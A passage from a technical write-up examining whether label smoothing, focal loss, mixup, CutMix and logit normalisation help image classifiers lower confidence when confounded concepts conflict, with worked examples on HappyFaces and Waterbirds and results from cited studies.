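| 0.1 | 1,666 | 17.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 24.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 27.4% | 3.8% |

A vision transformer showed the same trend more mildly. Its error rate on confidently classified sketches rose from 6.3% without smoothing to 20.0% at a smoothing strength of 0.3.

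The number of sketches in the top 10% by confidence is as informative as the error rates, because it doesn't depend on which answers were right. Without smoothing, 19.9% of the photographs and 2.3% of the sketches reached the top 10%. At a smoothing strength of 0.3, the shares were 16.8% and 4.6%. Confidence became a poorer guide to which images came from the less familiar collection, even though smoothing is meant to make networks less confident.

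Sketches, however, change an image's style without introducing conflicting concepts. A drawing of a goldfish lacks the orange colour and the texture of scales, but its other features still indicate "goldfish", whereas the cues in a smiling face marked SAD disagree. A network that relies only on the word also handles that face as well as any other "sad" picture, so smoothing would leave the face's confidence rank unchanged. The sketch result is better evidence against the more general hope that smoothing lowers confidence most on the inputs a network handles badly. It suggests that on Waterbirds, where mistakes are concentrated among the conflict inputs, smoothing is at least as likely to weaken the separation between those inputs and the rest as to strengthen it.

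Experiments on unfamiliar inputs gave similar results. Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on three collections of small images and used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated these from other kinds of images. Every smoothing strength they tried lowered the AUROC, and larger strengths lowered it more, even where smoothing improved accuracy and ECE. They suggest an explanation based on *outlier exposure*, which trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on unfamiliar images. In their account, label smoothing trains the network to do this slightly on familiar images, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

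Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They found that training recipes designed for the highest accuracy can narrow the range of top logits and make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, but they did not separate the effect of label smoothing from the effects of the recipes' other ingredients.

### Repairing the order with logit normalisation

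Some of the damage is reversible. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, examined 84 ready-made ImageNet classifiers, some of which were accurate but surprisingly bad at ranking their own mistakes. Their remedy, logit normalisation, leaves the network alone and replaces softmax confidence with a different score. It subtracts the average logit $\bar{z}$ from every logit, divides by the overall size of the result, and takes the largest value:

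$$s = \max_k \frac{z_k-\bar{z}}{\lVert z-\bar{z}\rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v\rVert_p = \Bigl(\sum_k |v_k|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

A user picks the power $p$ that ranks mistakes best on held-out data. Cattelan and Silva note that the divisor acts like a temperature that varies with the input, so unlike a single temperature it can reorder inputs freely when there are many classes.

Xia and colleagues explain why this helps smoothed networks in particular. Among predictions with the same softmax confidence, their smoothed networks tended to have a higher top logit when they were wrong, as the uneven push would lead us to expect. Softmax confidence ignores this difference, whereas the normalised score responds to it. Take two inputs in a four-class problem:

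| | Logits | Softmax confidence | Normalised score ($p=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Second input | 4, 1, −2.5, −2.5 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The two inputs have nearly the same softmax confidence, but normalisation ranks the second, which has the higher top logit, well below the first. The new ranking is better if inputs like the second are misclassified more often.

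In the experiments of Xia and colleagues, smoothed networks with normalisation rejected errors about as well as unsmoothed ones and kept their gain in accuracy. Normalisation made little difference to the unsmoothed networks, whose top logits contained no such extra information. It also failed in some cases, such as a street scene where a large misclassified area kept its high confidence. Cattelan and Silva report that the gains in their tests persisted when the test images differed from the training images.

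With two classes, though, this repair fails. Logit normalisation gives every input the same score, so it cannot rank the pictures in HappyFaces or Waterbirds. After we subtract the average, the logits are $z/2$ and $-z/2$, and dividing by their size gives a score of $2^{-1/p}$, whatever $z$ was. For $p=2$, a clear agreement picture, a conflict picture and a blurred one all score 0.71.

Adding a third class, "angry", would make the score informative again, but only for a network that uses both the face and the word. Such a network might give a smiling face marked SAD the logits 1, 1 and −2, which score 0.41, and an agreement picture the logits 2, −1 and −1, which score 0.82. Softmax confidence would already be below one half on the conflict picture, so it would signal the conflict without normalisation. If the network reads only the word, neither normalisation nor temperature scaling can separate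 the two pictures.

### Tighter clusters

In an older study, Müller and colleagues looked at how label smoothing changes the penultimate layer, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. In networks trained without smoothing, the examples of each class formed a broad cluster. With smoothing, the clusters were much tighter, and three classes plotted together formed a regular triangle. This shape arises because the smoothed target assigns equal probability to all the wrong classes, so training moves each example to the same distance from all of them.

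Label smoothing also discards information about how individual examples resemble other classes. In an ImageNet network trained without smoothing, some poodles lay closer than others to the cluster for tench, a kind of fish. Smoothing "virtually erased" that information. Müller and colleagues also estimated how much the difference between two classes' logits reveals about which training example produced it. With smoothing, the estimate fell late in training to slightly above one bit, just enough to identify which of the two classes the example belongs to.

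The loss of information matters for *distillation*, in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without label smoothing had 0.67% error, and its student had 0.74%. Training the teacher with label smoothing reduced its own error to 0.59% but increased its student's to 0.91%.

Later researchers disputed how general this harm is. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the tight clusters but argued that they also make similar classes easier to separate, and concluded that smoothing and distillation are compatible. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) examined the disagreement and traced a systematic problem to distillation at high temperatures.

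There is stronger evidence for the tightening itself. Zhou and colleagues found that smoothing reduced the spread within classes from 0.311 to 0.263 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. When they reused each network's internal features to classify the small images of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81.4% without smoothing and 74.6% with it.

In cases of concept ambiguity, label smoothing could discard the evidence of a conflict. If all the training pictures of smiling faces marked HAPPY collapse towards one point, the penultimate layer may record little beyond the class, and the mouth and the word may no longer be distinguishable there. This collapse doesn't determine where a new picture will land, since Müller and colleagues saw a cluster that was tight on training images spread out again on unseen ones. Even so, after label smoothing, a network that sets a temperature for each input might have to use an earlier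 layer to detect both features.

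## Does focal loss help, since it treats easy and hard examples differently?

Label smoothing softens every training label by the same amount. Focal loss changes how much each example counts without changing its label, so it might put extra weight on the inputs where the concepts conflict.

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for programs that find objects in photographs. Such a detector may check around 100,000 locations in an image, of which only a few contain an object. Each empty location adds very little to the cross-entropy loss once the detector handles it well, but together they swamp the objects. Focal loss therefore multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as an example gets easier:

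$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy, and Lin and colleagues got their best results with $\gamma=2$.

| $p$ | Cross-entropy | Factor at $\gamma=2$ | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.173 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.81 | 1.865 |

The example at 0.5 has about 7 times the loss of the example at 0.9 under cross-entropy, and about 164 times under focal loss.

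This suggests an argument that focal loss would signal ambiguity. A network that relies on one concept does badly on conflict inputs, so these are its hard examples. Focal loss concentrates training on them, which pushes the network to use the other concept too. A network that uses both concepts would have middling confidence when they disagree. The argument holds only if the training data contains conflict inputs and they are hard for the network.

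### When every example fits both concepts

Under complete confounding, the facial expression and the word never conflict in training, so no example is hard because of a conflict. The focal loss factor depends only on $p$, and a smiling face marked HAPPY is equally easy for a network that uses the mouth and a network that uses the word.

Suppose the lettering in the HappyFaces pictures is three times as prominent as the mouth, so that the simple network's logit for "happy" is $am+3bw$. Starting from zero, each training step raises $b$ by three times as much as $a$. All the training pictures have the same $p$, so at each step focal loss scales both increases by the same factor, which changes how fast the weights grow but not their ratio. With or without focal loss, the network classifies the smiling face marked SAD as "sad", with a logit 80% as large in magnitude as on an ordinary picture.

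Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, saw something similar in a two-weight model trained on artificial data. The model divided the inputs between the classes in the same way whether it was trained with cross-entropy or focal loss, but focal loss produced smaller weights and less confident mistakes.

Real pictures vary more than this. If some captions are smudged, a network that relies on the word will do poorly on those pictures, and focal loss will give them extra weight. That could push the network towards using the mouth. Faint smiles would likewise push a network that relies on the mouth towards using the word. Neither effect depends on conflict between the word and the mouth, so whether the network uses both features would depend on which pictures were unclear.

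### When a few examples break the pattern

Focal loss helps more when confounding is partial. In the hypothetical background-only Waterbirds classifier's training set, the 240 conflict images are 5% of the examples but account for 72% of the total cross-entropy. With focal loss at $\gamma=2$, they account for 99% of the total loss. Using features of the bird would remove most of that loss.

All of this extra weight comes from labelled conflict examples, which help with any loss. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) measured this for ordinary training on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on their matching background. When that share was 95%, accuracy on the worst group was 71.3%. It fell to 48.7% at 99% and to 30.3% at 100%, when no conflict examples remained.

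The weight is also temporary. Once a network has memorised the conflict images, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did, $p$ is close to 1 on them too, so the factor is close to zero.

Even if focal loss works as hoped, the network may not signal ambiguity. The Waterbirds labels always follow the bird, so a network that learns from the conflict images should classify by the bird. It could then be very confident about a waterbird in a forest. Its accuracy would improve because the labels had resolved the ambiguity.

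### A test on sentence pairs

Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022), in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, tested whether focal loss makes a network rely less on shortcuts. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their training data of about 433,000 sentence pairs, a second sentence made up of words from the first usually follows from it, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. Only about 250 pairs contradict this shortcut and two related ones. They tested the model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which a model using the shortcuts would score 50%.

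The model scored 52.2% with cross-entropy and 59.5% with focal loss at $\gamma=5$, the best value tried. The results for the word-overlap shortcut show where the gain came from.

| $\gamma$ | Accuracy where the shortcut is right | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 97.6% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 90.9% | 23.9% |
| 10 | 15.2% | 90.5% |

The model answered "does not follow" more often on both kinds of pair, and at $\gamma=10$ it gave that answer most of the time. The average of the two columns never passes 58%, so the model got only slightly better at telling the pairs apart.

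Even the modest gain may be partly due to early stopping. Rajič and colleagues stopped each run when held-out loss was lowest, and they suspect this left the models undertrained. Without early stopping, cross-entropy scored 64.8% and focal loss with $\gamma=0.5$ scored 65.2%.

Adding labelled examples worked much better. Putting 1,000 random HANS examples into the training data raised the cross-entropy model's score from 52.2% to 94.2%. With the same examples, focal loss scored only 82.7% at $\gamma=2$ and 67.6% at $\gamma=5$. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that focal loss helps a model learn more from a few exceptions.

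### Choosing the weights differently

Mukhoti and colleagues also proposed a version that varies $\gamma$ by example, with $\gamma=5$ when $p$ is below 0.2 and $\gamma=3$ otherwise. This changes little for a misclassified conflict image. At $p=0.1$, the gradient is 1.35 times that of cross-entropy with $\gamma=5$ and 1.29 times with $\gamma=3$. The rule also uses only the probability of the label, so under complete confounding it cannot distinguish the concepts any better than a fixed $\gamma$.

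Taking the factor from a second classifier that relies on the shortcut is more effective. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) does this with a model that receives only the part of the input carrying the shortcut. An example then keeps its weight as long as this second classifier gets it wrong, even after the main network has learned it. In a comparison that Rajič and colleagues compiled, this method scored 69.3% on HANS, about 4 points above plain focal loss.

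Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias*, trained the second classifier to favour whatever is easiest to learn, so nobody has to name the shortcut. They tested the method on coloured digits, where each digit usually appears in its own colour. The method raised accuracy from 43.7% to 71.6% when 0.5% of the training images broke this pattern, but lowered it from 94.9% to 85.2% when 20% did, probably because colour was no longer the easier feature.

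Both methods still need labelled exceptions. Under complete confounding, the shortcut classifier classifies every example correctly, so all their weights shrink towards zero and no group of examples stands out.

### Why confidence falls

Focal loss does lower confidence, though for reasons unrelated to conflict. Mukhoti and colleagues explain this with a bound. If $q$ is the target distribution and $\hat p$ the network's prediction, then for $\gamma \ge 1$

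$$\text{focal loss} \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat p)-\gamma H(\hat p).$$

The first term measures how far the prediction is from the target. The second, $H$, is the entropy of the prediction, which is larger when the probability is spread more evenly. The bound suggests that focal loss rewards spread-out predictions, but the bound doesn't determine which prediction has the lowest loss.

A loss is *strictly proper* if its expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, but *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that focal loss is not. With two classes, the prediction that minimizes expected focal loss is always less confident than the true probability, unless that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

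Suppose 97% of the labels for some kind of picture are "happy". With $\gamma=2$, the expected focal loss of predicting "happy" with probability $x$ is

$$-0.97\,(1-x)^2\log x \;-\; 0.03\,x^2\log(1-x).$$

Predicting 0.97 gives a loss of 0.099. At that confidence, the "happy" labels contribute almost nothing, while the rare "sad" labels contribute nearly their full cross-entropy. Lowering the prediction therefore reduces the loss, which reaches its minimum of 0.039 at about 0.785.

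The HappyFaces labels have no exceptions, so focal loss, like cross-entropy, is lowest at full confidence. The difference is that training slows down sooner. At a logit of 3, the gradient that raises the logit is about 150 times smaller with focal loss at $\gamma=2$ than with cross-entropy. The logit still keeps rising slowly under focal loss, whereas label smoothing at a strength of 0.1 stops it at about 2.94.

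### A temperature hidden in the loss

Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, split focal loss into a fixed formula that raises the network's confidence and a strictly proper loss applied to the result. Training with focal loss is thus the same as attaching the formula to the network, training with the proper loss, and then removing the formula before reading the confidence.

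With two classes, that step is almost the same as temperature scaling. Komisarenko and Kull found that the matching temperature roughly follows

$$\frac{1}{T}\approx 0.95\,\gamma+0.85,$$

which is about 0.36 for $\gamma=2$. In the example above, the best prediction of 0.785 has a logit of 1.30. Dividing by 0.36 gives about 3.6, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.97, close to the true share of "happy" labels.

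The step always gives a larger output for a larger logit, so removing it cannot change how inputs rank by confidence. If the background-only Waterbirds classifier fits its data perfectly under focal loss with $\gamma=2$, its confidence falls from 0.984 to 0.82 on land and from 0.852 to 0.66 on water, but land still ranks above water. With two classes, then, focal loss can improve the ranking only if its proper part leads training to a different network than cross-entropy would.

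The hidden temperature also explains why focal loss often improves calibration. Komisarenko and Kull estimate that correcting the overconfidence of a network trained with cross-entropy typically takes a temperature of 2 to 2.5. Focal loss makes the network underconfident on its training data by a similar amount, so the two errors roughly cancel. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 and measured an ECE of 17.5% with cross-entropy and 5.1% with focal loss at $\gamma=3$. The best temperature after training was 2.1 with cross-entropy and 1.1 with focal loss.

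Focal loss can also overcorrect, leaving the network underconfident. On two-class film reviews, focal loss with $\gamma=3$ increased ECE from 7.4% to 16.1%, and the network then needed a temperature of 0.5 to raise its confidence. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *A Comparative Study of Confidence Calibration in Deep Learning* that focal loss reduced ECE on CIFAR-10 from 3.6% to 1.2%, but that combining it with mixup raised ECE to 27.9%.

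With three or more classes, the confidence-raising step differs more from temperature scaling, and removing it can change the ranking of inputs by confidence. Like a higher temperature, removing the step may move conflict pictures up this ranking when the network splits its probability between two classes. Suppose the true probabilities of "happy", "sad" and "angry" are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for one picture and 0.58, 0.42 and 0 for another. The predictions that minimize focal loss with $\gamma=2$ have confidences of about 0.48 and 0.53, so the second picture moves above the first.

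Focal loss sometimes produces a network that ranks inputs differently. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the entropy of the networks' predictions separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. Switching from cross-entropy to focal loss at $\gamma=3$ raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.97 for one network, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 for another. House numbers are unfamiliar inputs rather than conflict inputs for a network trained on animals and vehicles, so these results don't show whether focal loss helps signal concept ambiguity. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports almost no change in how well confidence separated right from wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 itself, with an AUROC of 0.908 for ordinary training and 0.907 for focal loss.

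## Does mixup ever create an input on which the concepts conflict?

Unlike temperature scaling, label smoothing and focal loss, mixup creates new training images, so it might supply the inputs on which the concepts conflict that a completely confounded training set lacks.

Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. It takes two training images at random, averages them pixel by pixel, and averages their labels in the same proportion:

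$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

If $\lambda=0.7$, a smiling HAPPY picture blended with an unsmiling SAD one looks like a double exposure in which the happy picture is stronger, and its target is 70% "happy". Each training step uses new random pairs and a new random $\lambda$. The setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly the pictures are mixed. At $\alpha=1$, every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. When $\alpha$ is small, most blends stay close to one of the two originals.

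Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) found in *On Mixup Training* that mixup improves calibration. They trained several kinds of network on standard image datasets and compared mixup with ordinary training and label smoothing. These are their results for an 18-layer network.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 0.023 | 78.3% | 0.049 |
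| Weak mixup ($\alpha$ = 0.4 or 0.5) | 96.2% | 0.019 | 79.6% | 0.035 |
| Strong mixup ($\alpha$ = 1) | 96.0% | 0.100 | 79.5% | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing (0.1) | 95.5% | 0.089 | 79.1% | 0.066 |

Weak mixup reduced the calibration error, but strong mixup increased it by making the networks underconfident. The benefit lasted through 1,000 passes over the training data and also appeared in text classifiers, where mixup blends the numerical codes for words. But a later paper, *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2023), describes a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, and cites a finding that mixup can worsen calibration when temperature scaling follows it.

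### A blend keeps the concepts in step

Blending a smiling HAPPY picture equally with an unsmiling SAD one produces an image with both faces and both words at half strength. It doesn't produce a smile with only the word SAD. The soft label therefore teaches the network to be cautious about pictures halfway between the classes, not about pictures in which the mouth and the word disagree.

This is easy to prove for features that vary linearly. Let $m(x)$ and $w(x)$ be the mouth and word features from the label smoothing example, except that they can now take any value from −1 to +1. Suppose that both features blend in the same proportion as the pixels, and that $m=w$ on every training picture. Then on any blend

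$$m(\tilde{x})=\lambda m(x_i)+(1-\lambda)m(x_j)=\lambda w(x_i)+(1-\lambda)w(x_j)=w(\tilde{x}).$$

Every blend of training pictures has $m=w$, so no blend can equal a clear smile marked SAD, which has $m=1$ and $w=-1$. The simple network's logit, $am+bw$, is therefore $(a+b)m$ on every blend. As with label smoothing, the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, so a network that uses only the word can have the same loss as one that uses both features.

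The proof requires the two features to be equally strong in each picture, which complete confounding does not guarantee. Suppose one picture has a broad smile and faint lettering ($m=1$, $w=0.3$), and another has a barely unsmiling mouth and bold lettering ($m=-0.3$, $w=-1$). Each picture fits both concepts. But if plain mixup blends them equally, it creates a mild conflict input with $m=0.35$ and $w=-0.35$, which on balance shows a smile and the word SAD. The label for this input is 50-50.

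Whether that helps depends on how much each feature varies. If the smiles and the lettering vary by similar amounts, the simple network's mixup loss is lowest when it weights them equally, which gives it a confidence of 0.5 on a clear conflict picture. If the lettering is always equally bold and only the smiles vary, the strength of the word in a blend matches the soft label exactly, and the loss is lowest when the network gives the mouth no weight. Printed captions tend to vary less than faces, so mixup could well push a HappyFaces network towards relying only on the word.

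The proof also does not apply to deep networks, because their features do not vary linearly with the pixels. Suppose a network's mouth detector switches to "smile" once the happy picture makes up 30% of a blend, while its word detector switches to HAPPY only at 60%. Between those points the detectors disagree, and the label is between 30% and 60% "happy". Training on such blends could train the later layers to produce uncertain predictions when the detectors disagree, and some theory suggests that mixup leads nonlinear networks to learn more features of each class.

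What a network learns from blended images may not carry over to ordinary ones. Blended images are easy to recognise, so a network could learn to be uncertain about them and stay certain about everything else, including an unblended photograph of a smiling face marked SAD. The mixup loss does not penalise this, because under complete confounding the blends do not include such a photograph.

### Which part of mixup lowers confidence

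*On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) shows that mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on altered data. Each image first moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the average training image, and its label moves the same fraction towards the average label. Random noise is then added to the image and the label together.

The first step contains label smoothing. If $\bar\theta$ is the average share of the larger ingredient in a blend, the shifted label is

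$$\bar{y}+\bar\theta\,(y_i-\bar{y}),$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average label. With balanced classes this is exactly a smoothed label of strength $1-\bar\theta$. At $\alpha=0.4$ the average share is about 0.84, so a HappyFaces picture has an average target of about 0.92 for its own class. At $\alpha=1$ the share is 0.75 and the target falls to 0.875, which helps to explain why strong mixup left the networks of Thulasidasan and colleagues underconfident. For a linear classifier, Carratino and colleagues prove that this shift makes predictions less certain on average, provided the classifier was more certain than someone who simply quoted the class frequencies.

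An experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues also suggests that mixup's calibration gain comes from mixing the labels. When they blended images as usual but gave each blend the full label of whichever original contributed more, the gain disappeared.

The noise, by contrast, acts roughly as a penalty on sensitivity. It discourages the network's output from changing faster or slower than a good linear fit would as the image changes. This could matter for concept ambiguity, since a network that relies on the word is very sensitive to the word and insensitive to the mouth. But the noise for each picture is itself a combination of training pictures. If mouth and word are equally strong in all of them, the noise always changes both by the same amount. The penalty then limits how the output responds when the two change together, but not when the word changes alone.

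Carratino and colleagues prove that, for linear models trained with squared error, mixup does not change which model fits best. Under complete confounding, many models fit equally well, and mixup does not narrow the choice among them.

They also propose a correction for networks trained with mixup. At test time, the user moves each new image towards the average training image, as training did, and divides the logits by $\bar\theta$. With balanced classes, this division is temperature scaling with a temperature of about 0.84 at $\alpha=0.4$, and it restores some of the confidence that mixup removed. The correction improved accuracy and calibration on ordinary CIFAR test images. On corrupted images, its performance relative to uncorrected mixup worsened as the corruption became stronger.

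### Pasting patches with CutMix

*CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) replaces a rectangle in one training image with the same region of another instead of blending the two images. It mixes the labels in proportion to area, so if the pasted patch covers a quarter of the image, its class gets a quarter of the label.

Pasting a patch from one picture onto another can create true conflict inputs even under complete confounding. If a patch from a SAD picture covers the word on a HAPPY one but not the mouth, the result is a smiling face marked SAD. The face and the word are both intact, unlike in an image made by blending the two pictures.

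The labels can also be right for signalling ambiguity. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024) describes CutMix in terms of patches. If an image has $P$ patches and a set $S$ of them comes from another image, the other image's label gets weight $|S|/P$. Suppose a HappyFaces picture has one patch with the mouth, one with the word and two with plain background, and a coin toss decides which of two pictures each patch comes from. When one picture is happy and the other sad, 8 of the 16 possible results are conflict pictures. Four of these show a smile with the word SAD. They contain one, two, two and three patches from the happy picture, so their average label is 50% "happy".

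If the two classes are equally common and pairs are chosen at random, a network that fits these data perfectly but cannot detect where the patches came from has a confidence of 0.50 on conflict pictures and about 0.92 on agreement pictures. A threshold between these values would completely separate the two kinds of picture. A network that uses only the word could not match these targets, so using both features now lowers the training loss.

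Real CutMix falls short of this ideal. It cuts a single rectangle with the same proportions as the picture, so it can separate the mouth from the word only if they are far enough apart, which is hard when the word is written across the face. The network might also learn to recognise the straight edges of a pasted patch and lower its confidence only when they are present. Some concepts, such as the shape and colour of a digit, share the same pixels, so no cut can separate them.

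Waterbirds has another problem, because the background surrounds the bird. CutMix can paste a rectangle containing a waterbird over the landbird in a forest picture, but it can't replace the whole background while leaving the bird in place. If the patch covers a quarter of the picture, the result is a waterbird in a forest with the label 75% "landbird". A landbird pasted into an ocean picture likewise gets 75% "waterbird". Training on these images would lower confidence on conflict inputs somewhat, though less for smaller birds, because their patches cover less of the picture. It would also teach the network to rely on the background more than the bird.

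Yun and colleagues also tried giving every pasted picture a 50-50 label, regardless of how much area was pasted in. On CIFAR-100, this version had an error rate of 15.2%, compared with 14.5% for standard CutMix and 16.5% without CutMix. On Waterbirds, it would remove the bias towards the background. But it would give a 50-50 label even to a forest picture with only a corner of ocean pasted in, so it would lower confidence on agreement inputs too.

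The experiments on shifted backgrounds and rare groups are less encouraging than the four-patch example, although they measure accuracy, not confidence. *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) tested networks that learn image features by comparing pictures, and found neither mixup nor CutMix effective against changed backgrounds. A version of mixup that blends pictures with backgrounds did help. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang et al., 2022) used CutMix on random pairs of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the rival concept. Accuracy on the worst group was 46.4%, compared with 47.8% for ordinary training, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. Hair and face are close together in a portrait, so a rectangular cut can't easily separate them.

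Yun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and measured how well they distinguished its images from those of seven other sources, including random noise. The AUROC was 0.873 with ordinary training, 0.944 with CutMix and only 0.493 with mixup. Thulasidasan and colleagues, however, had found that mixup helped when they used a different network and training set. It raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.833 against photographs from unseen classes, and from 0.733 to 0.959 against random noise. Mixup's effect on unfamiliar images therefore depends on the details of training, and neither study tested familiar features in conflicting combinations.

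### Choosing which images to mix

Under partial confounding, plain mixup can blend the few conflict images already in the training set. In Waterbirds, about 3.4% of random pairs show different types of bird on the same background. An equal blend of a landbird and a waterbird, both in a forest, has a 50-50 label although the background is all forest, so the background cannot explain the label. Another 6.1% of pairs show the same type of bird on different backgrounds. Their blends keep a full "landbird" or "waterbird" label, which trains the network to ignore the background. The remaining 90% or so of pairs fall into neither group.

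Yao and colleagues therefore mix only these two useful kinds of pair, in a method called LISA. They compared it with random mixing and with giving extra weight to the small groups.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Mixup with random pairs | 81.0% | 56.2% |
| Extra weight for small groups, no mixing | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| LISA | 91.8% | 89.2% |

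Random mixup lowered accuracy on the worst group. Yao and colleagues also trained a second classifier to guess the background from the network's logits. It was right 95.0% of the time after ordinary training, 94.5% after random mixup and 90.3% after LISA. Some of that accuracy is unavoidable because bird and background usually match, but random mixup barely reduced it. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) similarly reports that a network trained with weak mixup correctly classified 98.4% of Waterbirds test images with their original backgrounds and 76.7% with the backgrounds flipped.

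The table also shows that most of LISA's gain can be achieved without mixing. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad, 2023) tested this by picking pairs with the same kinds of rule but training on the two images separately instead of blending them. On Waterbirds the results were similar, and the best form of selective mixing did no better than drawing equally from all four groups. Picking pairs that share a background but differ in bird type brings in the rare conflict images far more often, and this accounts for the improvement. Blending itself did help on another dataset, of yearbook portraits from different periods.

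LISA cannot run on Waterbirds-100% because neither kind of pair exists there. Likewise, Yao and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for LISA includes an error term that grows without limit as the share of conflict examples approaches zero.

LISA also needs someone to record the background of each image. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) removes that requirement for text classifiers. Its method first trains a small, weak model, which tends to rely on shortcuts, and treats the examples that model gets wrong as the ones that break the pattern. For every other example, it picks a pattern-breaking example with the same label and blends that example's internal representation into the original's, at a weight of up to one half. On three tasks that compare pairs of texts, average accuracy rose from 50.7% to 67.1% on test sets where the shortcuts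 fail and fell from 87.8% to 87.4% on ordinary test sets.

The method still needs the data to contain examples that break the pattern, as do the shortcut classifiers that researchers have combined with focal loss. On completely confounded data, the weak model would misclassify only blurred or mislabelled pictures, and blending those into the rest would not separate the mouth from the word.

The method of Korakakis and colleagues is not designed to signal ambiguity, even with suitable examples. It blends two examples that share a label and gives the blend that label at full weight, so the network could become confident on conflict inputs too.

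## When does a conflict lower confidence, and do these techniques make that more likely?

A conflict lowers a network's confidence when the network uses both concepts, because they then push its logit in opposite directions. Its confidence falls further when it relies on the two more evenly. To signal ambiguity, a technique therefore has to change this balance, which shrinking every logit doesn't do.

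### An example with two features

In the simple linear classifier for HappyFaces, the word is three times as prominent as the mouth. Happy training pictures are represented as (3, 1), sad ones as (−3, −1), and an unsmiling face marked HAPPY as (3, −1). The logit on this conflict picture is 80% as large as on an ordinary one, with or without focal loss.

The same ratio holds for all four techniques. Each gradient descent step changes the weights by a sum of multiples of training examples, and every example is a multiple of (3, 1). Weights that start at zero therefore always equal $c(3,1)$ for some number $c$, which gives a logit of $10c$ on an agreement picture and $8c$ on a conflict picture.

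The techniques change only $c$. Label smoothing and focal loss alter the size of each step but not its direction. Mixup creates new examples by blending existing ones, but a blend of two points on a line lies on the same line. Temperature scaling divides the final logits by one number, which is equivalent to dividing $c$ by that number.

| Training | Agreement logit | Agreement confidence | Conflict confidence |
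|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, stopped at a logit of 7 | 7.00 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Temperature fitted to 97% accuracy | 3.48 | 0.970 | 0.942 |
| Label smoothing, strength 0.1 | 2.94 | 0.950 | 0.913 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma=2$, 3% of labels flipped | 1.29 | 0.785 | 0.738 |
| Mixup, every $\lambda$ equally likely | 3.54 | 0.972 | 0.944 |

The temperature row assumes that 3% of the held-out labels are wrong, and the focal loss row assumes the same of the training labels. Without wrong labels, the logits in these two rows would have no finite best value.

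The drop in confidence on conflict pictures grows from 0.003 with plain training to 0.047 with focal loss, but the larger drop does not make these pictures easier to pick out when some pictures are clearer than others. We can vary clarity by multiplying both features in each picture by a random factor drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. All the training pictures still lie on the same line, so the 80% ratio does not change. The AUROC is then 0.69 for every row of the table, and a threshold that accepts 95% of agreement pictures also accepts 81% of conflict pictures.

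What does matter is how prominent the features are relative to each other. If their strengths are $a$ and $b$, the weights are $c(a,b)$ and

$$\frac{\text{conflict logit}}{\text{agreement logit}}=\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}.$$

The strengths appear squared because a prominent feature contributes a larger number to the logit, and training also gives it a larger weight.

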